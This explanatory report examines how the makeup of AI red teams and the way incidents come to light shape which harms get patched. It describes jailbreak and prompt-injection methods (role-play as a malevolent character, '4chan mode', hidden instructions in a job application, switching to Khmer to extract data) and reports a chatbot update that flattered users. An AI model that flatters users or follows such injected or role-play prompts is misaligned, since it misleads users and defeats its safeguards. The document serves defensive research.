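# How red-team composition and the origin of incidents shape which AI harms get patched

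## What red teaming, incidents and patches are

Companies that build AI systems look for harmful failures before they release a product, and learn of others afterwards from researchers, users, courts and the press. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update that made the chatbot flatter people and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its staff had been discussing that risk for a while before the update, and some of its testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company withdrew the update days later, after the widespread reports described in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

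Assessing how much depends on who finds a failure and how it comes to light requires some vocabulary. Most of the terms come from military and computer-security practice, and several changed meaning when they were applied to AI.

### Red teaming

Red teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system fail or do harm, so that its makers can fix what goes wrong. To test a chatbot, people type prompts, the text a user gives the model, and look at the responses. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, describes three situations that testers commonly act out. They may play an ordinary person who asks for health tips and should not be encouraged to starve, or a fraudster or terrorist who wants help. They may also try to get past the safety filters, for instance by misspelling a forbidden word. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model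 to produce what its safety training should make it refuse.

The practice comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) instead credits the US military, whose presumed enemy during the Cold War was the Soviet Union. In both cases, some of an army's own people played the enemy and looked for weaknesses in its plans. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using teams to probe classified systems for weaknesses, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had come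 from the military or security.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that a security red team mostly looks for harm to the organisation that owns the system, such as data theft. An AI red team also looks for harm to the system's users and to people who have never used it. That makes success harder to recognise. Whether an intruder reached the customer records is a matter of fact, but someone has to judge whether an answer about dieting is dangerous or a joke about a religion is hateful. Gillespie and colleagues observe that companies rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful, or whether their teams are the right people to decide it. This is why red-team composition is of interest. It covers the testers' professions, expertise, countries, languages, gender, age and personal experience of a harm, any of which might affect what they think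 of trying and what they notice in the answers.

There is no agreed definition of what AI red teaming must include. A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, objected that this leaves open who should take part, what resources they should have, and what should happen to the findings, so two companies can both report that they red-teamed a model and mean quite different things.

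Red teams differ most visibly in who does the work. Internal red teams are employees, who know the product and can start early but may not be free to speak publicly about their concerns. External red teams are outside specialists, such as scientists, doctors or people who know a region's politics. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, value them for knowledge that staff lack and for a degree of independence. Public red teaming opens the exercise to volunteers, as at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, where more than 2,000 people tried to draw harmful output from large language models. In automated red teaming, a program, often another language model, writes the attacks, and a classifier, a program that sorts text or images into categories, marks the answers. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share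 of attempts that produced the harm.

Companies combine these methods. A person may discover a new kind of attack, and a model may then write a thousand variations on it. But the automated testing can count only the harms that its classifier detects, and people chose the examples used to train that classifier.

### Incidents and bug bounties

An incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did so. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition and notes that no consensus on a definition had emerged by July 2025. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "incident" only for events that cause actual harm and "hazard" for those that could plausibly lead to harm.

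An incident database is a public collection of such events, and its editors need stricter rules than those in a policy paper. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to open an incident record only when they can say what happened, to whom and in what setting. The harm must also be one that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't qualify if nobody relied on it. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power does qualify, as a near harm, because something outside the system prevented the injury.

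Such rules suit acute harm, which comes from one datable event, such as a crash, a wrongful arrest or a fraudulent bank transfer. Chronic harm builds up slowly without one, as when someone comes to depend on a chatbot's approval over many months. The OECD definition can cover some chronic harm, because a "series of events" can count. But the OECD builds its monitor from news articles, and a slow change in one person's life rarely makes the news. The OECD expects the monitor to include only a subset of what happens. This difference between the harms that occur and the harms that someone records is called reporting bias.

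A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, presents it as a way to reach researchers who may spot a vulnerability before an adversary exploits it. Each programme has a scope, which lists the flaws it accepts and those it refuses. OpenAI, for example, refuses jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language.

### Patching software and patching a model

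In ordinary software, a security flaw is usually a mistake in a particular place. Take SQL injection, an attack on websites that keep their records in a database. The site asks for a name, the attacker types a database command into the box, and the database carries out the command as if the site's programmers had written it. Programmers can prevent this by passing their command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it can never treat the text as an instruction. According to David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, this solves the problem at its root. Most software patches change only a few lines of code, and automatic updates deliver them to users.

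A language model consists of a vast number of numerical weights, adjusted during training, that together give a probability to each possible next fragment of text, so it has no faulty line of code to correct. The same question can get a refusal one day and a harmful answer the next. A flaw in a model is therefore a tendency to produce harmful outputs more often than it should across some large, poorly defined set of inputs.

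Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every thousand messages of a certain kind. A tester who sends a hundred such messages has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). If the public sends a million, the model will give about a thousand dangerous answers. Even if a tester sees a hundred safe answers after a patch, the model could still be failing at the same rate.

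In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a line in a job application telling it to approve the candidate. The name recalls SQL injection, but a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It processes both as text and predicts what text comes next. David C thinks it very possible that this vulnerability will never be fully fixed, and warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can keep rephrasing the instruction.

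It is also hard to remove the tendency by changing the weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cheaper methods, such as training a finished model a little further or trying to make it unlearn something, do not remove vulnerabilities reliably and sometimes only hide them better. Retraining from scratch is more reliable but too expensive to repeat for every discovery. Even a model trained on safe data may produce unsafe output, because it composes new text each time. If a company has published the weights, anyone can keep running an old copy. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies on bug reports, asks what a data scientist is supposed to do with a "patch".

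Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers cannot fully repair some conventional weaknesses either, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. In such cases the industry blocks known attacks, makes new ones harder and avoids relying on any single defence. AI companies do much the same, but for them weaknesses that cannot be fully repaired are the normal case. When they run a model on their own servers, they also have the advantage of being able to change it for every user at once.

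"Patch" and "fix" here mean any change that a company makes to stop a known failure. Retraining changes the model itself, by removing harmful material from the training data or adding examples of the behaviour that the company wants. A filter blocks certain inputs or outputs, by keyword or with a classifier, without changing the model. A changed instruction alters the system prompt, the standing text that the company places ahead of the conversation. A usage limit restricts who may use a feature, how often or for how long. Removal takes the feature away or, in a rollback, restores the previous version. These changes differ greatly in how much of the underlying problem they address. A keyword filter, for example, may block the exact sentence in a newspaper's screenshot while the model keeps the tendency that produced it.

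### From a finding to a fix

The process has five steps: someone looks for a harm, someone reports it, the company sorts the report, engineers make a fix, and the finding shapes the next tests. Real cases are less orderly; for instance, a company can learn of a harm from a newspaper story when nobody there had looked for it.

Many harms can be missed because no one tests for them. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's own staff generally make the first decisions about which areas a red team should test, and that outside testers may then refine or expand the list. If no one on the staff has thought of a harm, it will be tested only if the outside testers add it. Sometimes the law prevents testing. Ofcom noted in 2024 that companies could not directly test whether a model would produce child sexual abuse material, because making or possessing such material was a crime in the UK.

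A harm gets reported only if someone recognises it, knows where to report it and has a reason to do so. A bounty provides a reason, but only for harms within its scope. Chronic harm is harder to report because the person who suffers it may have no particular moment to describe and no single output to attach.

Triage is the sorting step, in which each report gets a type, a severity and an owner. According to Ahmad and colleagues, after a red-teaming campaign at OpenAI, the teams must decide whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the example violates it. If no policy applies, they must decide whether to write one or change the model's intended behavior. An unfamiliar kind of report therefore sets off a policy debate before anyone can treat it as a fault, and that might delay it.

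A report can get through all these stages and still not lead to a fix. Experts told Ofcom that firms find it difficult to add safeguards after red teaming, and that some skip this step because they are eager to launch. One said that a firm is less likely to act on a flaw that appears only after lengthy prompting, such as more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary people do not use the product that way. This reasoning suits jailbreaks better than it suits harms that arise because someone talks to a chatbot for a very long time.

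The fifth step feeds back into the first. A company can turn a tester's prompts into a regression test, which it stores and reruns on each new version to check whether an old failure has returned. These tests are useful and take little effort, but they cover only areas that somebody has already examined. Known problem areas also influence what the next red team examines, and Ofcom suggests that testers consult past incidents before they write their prompts. A harm that dropped out at an early step leaves no stored test and no past incident to consult. The effect should be strongest under reactive patching, where a company fixes failures after people have reported or publicised them instead of searching for them first.

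### The question

A company cannot fix everything at once and should fix its most dangerous failures first, so it is not evidence of bias that some harms wait longer than others. Testing for bias requires comparing harms that are equally frequent and severe. If a harm found by a familiar kind of tester or a newspaper gets fixed sooner than an equivalent one, the other lies in a blind spot, a class of harm that companies are less likely to find or fix than another of the same frequency and severity.

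Even in this form, the question is hard to answer. Some harms are harder to fix than others, and a fair comparison would have to account for that. Prompt injection, for example, would still lack a complete fix however much press coverage it received. The larger problem is establishing that two harms are "equally frequent". People know how often a harm occurs mostly from reports of it, and the harms that matter most to this question are the ones with few reports. An answer therefore needs some count of harms that does not come from the same testers and newspapers.

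## Whom AI companies choose as red teamers

A company's choice of red teamers affects which harms it looks for before the public can report any. OpenAI has used outside testers since 2022 and has published enough about them for a comparison over several years. Most of this information is in its system cards, the documents that a company releases with a model to describe its risks, testing and safeguards.

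The first of these exercises, in early 2022, tested DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers got past the defences against sexual images by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system.

### The GPT-4 and GPT-4o teams

OpenAI began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the model's release, and engaged more than 50 experts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, they came mainly from fairness research, AI alignment, trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose these fields partly because earlier models had shown problems there and partly because users were becoming more interested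 in them. It then looked for people with relevant research or other experience.

OpenAI acknowledged that its method favoured people with a lot of higher education or industry experience, and that the testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the US, Canada and the UK. It thought this had probably influenced how the testers interpreted some risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its recruiting probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". OpenAI added in a footnote that expertise can come from "lived experiences" as well as professional knowledge, but it did not report how many testers had expertise from lived experience.

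This is OpenAI's opinion of its own recruiting. It is believable, but OpenAI did not measure the effect, which would have required giving the same model to a differently chosen team and comparing what the two teams found.

A narrow team does not explain every failure that gets through. The GPT-4 system card listed overreliance on the model as one of twelve risk areas, and a footnote noted that sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer back to them, can get worse as models get larger. OpenAI published the card two years before it released the flattering update of April 2025, so the company already had people who had thought of the problem.

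The team for GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, was larger and more varied. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They reported expertise in 26 fields, including anthropology, child safety, linguistics and steganography (hiding messages inside other material).

The red teamers worked in four phases between early March and late June 2024. In the first, 10 people tested an early version using exchanges of one question and one answer. In the second, 30 people tested a version with some safeguards, using longer conversations as well. In the third, 65 people tested later versions with improved safeguards. In the fourth, 65 people talked to near-final versions in real time through the iPhone app.

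Variety was particularly useful for this product. During testing, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. In response, OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices and added a classifier that stops the output if the voice changes. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the testers' accents also helped OpenAI build tests of whether the model worked equally well for different speakers.

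The figures on countries and languages do not show how evenly the team was spread across them. Among 100 testers, 29 countries could mean 72 people from one country and one from each of the other 28. In describing the team, OpenAI did not break it down by country or report how much of the testing took place in each language. It also gave no figures for gender or age, although Ahmad and colleagues include both among the characteristics a company might consider when choosing a team.

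### How OpenAI decides whom to recruit

OpenAI recruits red teamers fairly late in the process that Ahmad and colleagues describe. Its staff first carry out threat modelling, working out what could go wrong, who might cause it and whom it might hurt. They consider where they expect the new model to be more capable, where earlier models caused problems under the content policy, and how people are likely to use the product. Ideally they attach a question or hypothesis to each area, such as whether the model could help someone find and exploit a software flaw.

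The companies choose red teamers only after setting their internal priorities. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), which summarises the paper, states that these priorities "guide the formation of red teams".

Companies choose red teamers according to the harms they already fear. Staff who worry about biological weapons recruit biologists, who ask the model about pathogens and find failures involving pathogens. Those failures are known problems by the time the next model arrives, which is a good reason to recruit biologists again. This can happen without anyone deciding that other harms matter less.

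Ahmad and colleagues illustrate how much red-teaming priorities can differ between models. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, the model's ability to act on its own, and any tendency to gain influence or resources (power-seeking). For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misinformation and to bias in how images represent people. Its autumn 2024 campaign to prepare the o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, covered jailbreaks, attack planning, natural science and AI research.

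Much of this makes sense, since a convincing fake photograph is a more obvious danger from an image generator than from a text model. But bias is a risk in both, and OpenAI's tests found that GPT-4 could reproduce demeaning stereotypes. OpenAI also had fairness researchers on the GPT-4 red team, so it did examine bias there, even though bias was a lower priority.

The instructions testers receive also affect how tightly the priorities limit the findings. OpenAI often lets testers explore freely when it wants to discover new risks. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 turned up misleading images, as the priorities would suggest, but also images of self-harm and jailbreaks that produced sexual content. The priorities therefore influence the search without fully determining it. Ahmad and colleagues don't report the figures needed to measure that influence, such as how many hours testers spent on each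 area and how many failures they found per hour.

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

By September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its account of outside testing had shifted mostly to organisations (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested what the model could do in biology and whether it refused dangerous requests. Irregular, a security lab, tested its hacking ability, and Gray Swan, which develops tests of AI systems' resistance to attack, ran 1,810 prompt injections against it. OpenAI also lists the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as outside evaluators of the model's alignment, which is roughly whether it behaves as its makers intend.

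OpenAI's choice of red teamers again matches the risks it feared. Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was also preparing for models that might reach the same level in biology.

OpenAI gives numbers for some of the people it consulted on biology. It invited 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to a two-day workshop on possible threats, and surveyed 14 outside experts when it set the scores that would cause concern on several new tests. It gives much less detail about the people who tested for jailbreaks. "Four private red-teaming organizations" did the outside work, but OpenAI does not name them or say how many people took part, where they came from, which languages they used or how long they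 spent. In the same part of the card, it estimates that one portion of its automated red teaming used 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary of the card, mentions external jailbreak testing and human red teaming but does not describe the testers.

OpenAI thus now discloses more about its methods, scores and some of the institutions involved, but less about the people who try to break the model's safeguards. In 2024 it reported that its testers spoke 45 languages, whereas the account of Astra's jailbreak testers has no comparable figure. This doesn't show that the teams became less varied, since four contractors could employ people from anywhere. OpenAI also keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards and withholds details that might help attackers, though a list of testers' languages seems unlikely to help them.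 OpenAI's disclosures don't show what Anthropic or Google reveal.

The time outside testers had is clearest when they publish their own account. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for OpenAI's next flagship model. SecureBio received access on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, 18 days after it started. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

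In a short test, SecureBio asked the model for help evading screening, the checks meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. An early version rarely refused when its separate biological filters were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with all the safeguards on had refused throughout, so the fix repaired a second line of defence. This is still a good example of what specialists can do when they have a precise question and a test ready.

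Eighteen days would be far too short to observe someone becoming dependent on a chatbot, and so would the four months of the GPT-4o exercise if the testers used the model only occasionally. OpenAI now tests for such harms partly through simulation. For Astra, it ran long conversations in which simulated users raised mental health problems, self-harm or emotional reliance on the model. This allows a lot of testing in a short time, but OpenAI built the conversations around cases its existing models had not handled well, so these tests also start from failures it knew about.

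### Access, trust and pay

Once a company has set its priorities, practical matters further limit whom it can choose, including which version of the model testers will receive. Ahmad and colleagues explain that an early version without safeguards can reveal what the model is capable of, but is harder to use and less like the eventual product. OpenAI found that specialists struggled to get anything useful out of GPT-4's base model, which had only learned to predict text. It gave them versions with further training. Testers can use the model with every safeguard in place only after its release, when the public is using it too.

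The way testers access a model also affects who can take part and what they try. A programming interface suits software engineers, who can write code that sends the model thousands of prompts. A chat window like ChatGPT's is open to anyone who can type and encourages exploration, while a data-labelling form steers people towards set tasks. A company that offers only a programming interface unintentionally excludes many potential testers.

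Some tests also require a great deal of trust. SecureBio received a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards, which OpenAI could hardly give to volunteers. The four organisations that tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra had "grey-box" access, meaning they could see part of how the system worked. They could tell which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack and adjust their next attempt. OpenAI values its long relationships with these firms because their testers learn its policies and can improve their methods from one launch to the next.

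OpenAI asked the four firms to look for jailbreaks that produced behaviour its policies were meant to block. It judged each jailbreak first by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked, and then by whether the model remained capable while jailbroken. None of the firms found one that met the criteria, which is reassuring about the safeguards. But the exercise would not have counted a harmful answer that no policy forbids, even if many testers had seen it, so the definition of a finding limited the results more than the choice of testers did.

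OpenAI took a similar approach with its "dots", personal agents that can read a user's email and use connected apps. It relied on "highly technical red-teamers deeply familiar with our models and systems", who posed as colleagues or online shops and tried to make the agents reveal private data. People with this expertise are well suited to playing thieves, but less suited to playing a customer who doesn't understand what the agent has permission to do.

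There is less information about pay. Ahmad and colleagues call fair compensation crucial, along with mental health support and informed consent, but give no rates. They warn that thinking like an attacker and reading harmful material can cause psychological harm, and they are especially concerned about people from marginalised groups. The work may therefore be hardest on red teamers who have experienced the harms they test for.

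Besides money, testers get early access to a model. Many have research or business interests, and early access can give them an advantage over competitors, which Ahmad and colleagues treat as a problem of fairness. It probably affects recruitment too. Early access is far more useful to an academic who studies language models than to a social worker, so a company that pays poorly should expect to attract more of these academics. Confidentiality agreements would have the same effect if they deter people whose employers won't let them sign, as would security clearances for work on classified subjects. How much any of this changes the makeup of a team is unknown.

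### Specialists or a broader group

The best argument for narrow expert teams is that other people often can't tell whether an answer is dangerous. When SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra on evading biological screening, one response received full credit on both of the benchmark's criteria. Expert reviewers then noticed possible problems with the method's efficiency and reliability that a layperson would have missed, and these left it unclear whether the method would work in practice.

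Red teamers also need to know more than they used to. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, OpenAI used a benchmark of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 specialists with doctorates. Astra scored 48.4%. If a model does better than most specialists at such problems, a company needs very good specialists to judge its answers. A biological attack could kill a great many people, so it may be right to spend heavily on this expertise even if other harms get less attention.

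A virologist's training, though, is little help in recognising an insult that depends on one region's politics. Broader teams can supply that knowledge and can also notice when a safeguard itself does harm. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI gives the example of a filter that may pass an innocent love story about a heterosexual couple but flag a similar story about queer characters. A team could easily miss this if none of its members would think of writing the second story.

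Ahmad and colleagues assign red teamers two jobs, writing prompts and evaluating the answers, and giving these jobs to different people resolves some of the disagreement. A broad group could write the prompts, and specialists could evaluate the answers that require their knowledge. This would cost more than using either group alone, and Ahmad and colleagues already describe external red teaming as too expensive for some organisations.

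If a company can't afford both specialists and a varied group of volunteers, its choice should depend on how well it understands the danger. For a known threat such as screening evasion, a few specialists with a good test are probably more useful than a hundred volunteers. For harms the company hasn't yet identified, it can't know which specialists to call, so a varied group seems the better choice.

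## Whether testers' backgrounds change what they find

People who argue for varied red teams assume that different testers find different failures. For example, a student in Ghana asked an image generator for "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery". The Ewe are a West African people, but the model drew a white man operating on a sheep. A tester who had never heard of the Ewe would not have typed the request, and one who saw only the picture might have dismissed it as a funny mistake.

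A tester's background could affect which attacks they try and whether they judge the result harmful. It could also affect whether an attack succeeds, if people who have faced a prejudice are better at getting a model to express it. If background mostly changes what people try, better instructions for the existing testers might be enough. But if it mostly changes how people judge the answers, a company needs different judges, no matter who writes the prompts.

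### Which attacks people try

The surgeon prompt comes from *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), which collected 26,139 pairs of a prompt and a harmful image from more than 500 students at four universities in Ghana, Nigeria, and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. The paper compares these with 3,025 pairs from Adversarial Nibbler, an open online challenge that used the same interface and drew an estimated 57% of its participants from North America.

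The students reported mostly stereotypes and bias, and little sexual content. Those in Nigeria submitted more hate and harassment, often about ethnicity, and those in India submitted more images about religion. Prompts containing Hausa or Yoruba relied mainly on sensitive terms and tended to produce hate about race or ethnicity. With English, Hindi and Kannada, students often chose "None" as the method of attack, which suggests that an ordinary request was enough to produce the harm.

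It is hard to tell how much of this comes from language, because language varied with location and the four sites ran the exercise differently. The universities in Ghana and Nigeria paid by the prompt, while those in India paid each student a fixed amount and set weekly quotas. Students in Ghana added written comments to 21% of their submissions, compared with 0.3% in Nigeria. A gap that large probably has more to do with how the sites ran the exercise than with the two cultures.

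The students also had a lot of coaching, while the online volunteers worked unsupervised. In workshops, organisers encouraged the students to use local metaphors and cultural symbols, and researchers reviewed their prompts every week and urged them to draw on their own lives. The comparison therefore shows what local people can find with encouragement, but not how much they would have found without it. In the online challenge, 74% of prompts contained a culturally specific term, compared with 58% of the students', though the students' references covered a wider range of subjects, including food, ritual and law.

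Still, coaching alone probably would not have led outsiders to some of these findings. Students objected to a cat's eye that suggested witchcraft, a man waving with his left hand, and fishermen from Ghana's Ga people working on a Tuesday, when fishing is taboo for them. The challenge's list of harms had no category for such things.

An earlier study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), had far more attacks on text models but could not test the effect of background. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid 324 US crowdworkers to attack its chatbots, and they made 38,961 attempts. Only 115 of the workers completed a survey about themselves. About 82% of these were white, and only one identified as Hispanic. Because the researchers had collected the data anonymously, they couldn't connect anyone's answers to their attacks. *STAR* (Weidinger,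 Mellor and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless cites this study to support the idea that attacks reflect the attackers' own limited experience.

The Anthropic data do show how much a few individuals can matter. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each. Some saved time by reusing a template, such as a request for an insulting word that starts with a given letter and targets a given group, and changing the letter and the group. Similarly, in Adversarial Nibbler, one person wrote much of the material that had no counterpart among the students' prompts. A table of recruits' characteristics can therefore give a misleading picture of who produced the findings.

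The crowdworkers also missed some kinds of harm, and none of them tried to get harmful computer code, although the models' training data included some code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found that they could get offensive answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character or enter "4chan mode", after the notorious web forum. The crowdworkers' data contained no such attacks. The two groups did use different attacks, but the staff also knew the models better and weren't paid by the task.

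### Whether the attacks work

Researchers can randomly assign which group each person attacks, although they can't randomly assign people an ethnicity. Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, did this in January 2024 with 225 red teamers living in the US, who held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. A program generated each set of instructions by randomly combining a rule to break, a level of aggression and a type of use to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the program also picked a target by race, gender or both, such as Black women. The researchers assigned half the attacks on each group to members of that group.

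The group's own members were not clearly better than outsiders at getting the chatbot to break its rules. Members got it to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for outsiders. They got it to break at least one rule in 41% of conversations, compared with 35% for outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant, though a larger study might confirm the second (p = 0.10).

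These testers attacked in English, using prejudices about race and gender that most Americans have heard many times. An outsider can probably recite them. Experience could matter more for a prejudice that is little known elsewhere, such as South Koreans' prejudice against graduates of universities outside the Seoul area (derogatorily called *jibangdae*).

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to get ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots to express that stereotype. In 45-minute sessions, the participants made 82 attacks and rated 52 as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. Many used their own experience. One participant, who had worked as a private tutor, told the chatbot to imagine a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university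 and then belittles the tutor to a friend.

Some of the harms were subtle. In 35 cases the chatbot assumed that regional graduates were inferior or that Seoul graduates were superior. Sometimes it treated discrimination as unavoidable and advised the person to overcome it, which participants consistently regarded as harmful.

One participant told the researchers that people who hadn't experienced the stereotype couldn't ask the deeper questions. That is plausible, but the study included no outsiders for comparison. The researchers also gave everyone templates for known attack techniques. The most popular technique, telling the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, worked in 26 of 37 attacks, and an outsider with the same template might have done as well. Participants who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes (r = 0.49), but they rated their own attacks, so they may have attacked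 better or just counted more answers as harmful.

Testers' language skills are also easy to confuse with their cultural backgrounds. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 specialists from nine countries to look for cultural bias in four language models. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 69.4% of the successful attacks were in regional languages and the rest in English. IMDA acknowledges that the testers' command of each language partly explains this. A Thai sociologist, for example, may write better prompts in Thai than in English.

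In the next challenge, more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to make apps reveal protected data. Success was a matter of fact this time, because a tester either obtained the hidden text or didn't. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get the data in English, but got it from the same app in Khmer at once with a simple question. The participant's identity can't explain the difference, because the same person tested the app in both languages. However, this is only one example, and IMDA does not report which language the participant tried first. If it was English, that experience could have helped in Khmer.

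### Whether people judge the answers harmful

Testers who read the same conversation often disagree about whether the attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations and rate the attack from 0 to 4. They then measured how well the reviewers and the original attacker agreed, using a statistic called Fleiss's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

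The four raters' agreement score was 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised the score to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's ratings raised it further, to 0.55. Some of the attacks, such as requests for a methamphetamine recipe, also needed expert knowledge to judge.

Annotators' backgrounds also explain some of their disagreement. Weidinger and colleagues usually gave conversations targeting a group to annotators from that group, but they also collected ratings from outsiders. Group members judged that the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For discriminatory stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

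At those rates, a company that asked only outsiders to judge 1,000 hate-speech conversations would record about 90 fewer failures. This estimate is uncertain because the two kinds of annotator mostly rated different conversations; only 17% of the conversations about groups went to both. Kim and colleagues overlook this when they say the study shows that members rate the "same conversation" as more harmful. Each annotator also rated dozens of conversations on average, so a standard significance test, which treats every rating as independent, would overstate the result's certainty. The combined figures are also unreliable. The outsiders' rate for both rules together should be about 41%, but the text gives 30% and a table gives 39%.

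The annotators' written explanations suggest that members and outsiders also notice different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot let a user's prejudiced remark pass, and were more likely to think a disclaimer showed the answer was acceptable. But Kim and colleagues' participants, who were all targets of the stereotype, also frequently blamed the chatbot for letting prejudice pass. Members' objections in one country may therefore be a poor guide to members' objections elsewhere.

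Positive stereotypes came up in Singapore as well. Testers there found it particularly effective to ask for something flattering, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people. An annotator who thinks of bias as insults could easily fail to flag the answer.

Professional expertise may matter less for recognising bias, at least as judged by trained annotators. In the 2024 challenge, the annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers that specialists had flagged, or 60%. In a follow-up exercise, they accepted 1,887 of the 3,104 answers flagged by 308 online participants, or 61%. The comparison is loose, because the online exercise covered fewer countries and people could join whenever they liked.

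### Using instructions instead of varied recruits

A company might hope to avoid recruiting a varied team by telling its existing testers exactly what to look for. The best evidence for this approach is that instructions strongly affect the topics people cover. Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with those of Anthropic's crowdworkers, those from the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, and those that ordinary users had flagged for undesirable chatbot behavior. A program sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 clusters by topic. The table gives the share of each set that fell into five of them.

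| Topic | Weidinger and colleagues | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 25% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Help with malicious acts | 1% | 21% | 1% | under 1% |
| Passwords and account security | under 1% | under 1% | 12% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 1% | under 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | 0% | under 1% | under 1% | 13% |

Testers given instructions about race and gender talked about those topics. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had much more freedom, often asked for help with malicious acts. The exercises also used different models and took place at different times, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

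The red-team challenge at DEF CON shows that recruiting many people doesn't guarantee broad coverage. The slides *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* count 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations, and mention 220 students whom a nonprofit flew in from 18 US states. But according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, the conversations were on 21 topics, and this list probably strongly influenced what people tried. ITPro Today reported that participants found it fairly hard to make the chatbots break their own rules and easy to make them state falsehoods.

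Scoring can also influence what testers look for. IMDA found that 86.1% of successful attacks in its 2024 challenge needed only one message, but it had rewarded single-message attacks because they are easier to turn into automated tests. The figure is good evidence that bias is easy to find, but weak evidence of how often it appears only in longer conversations.

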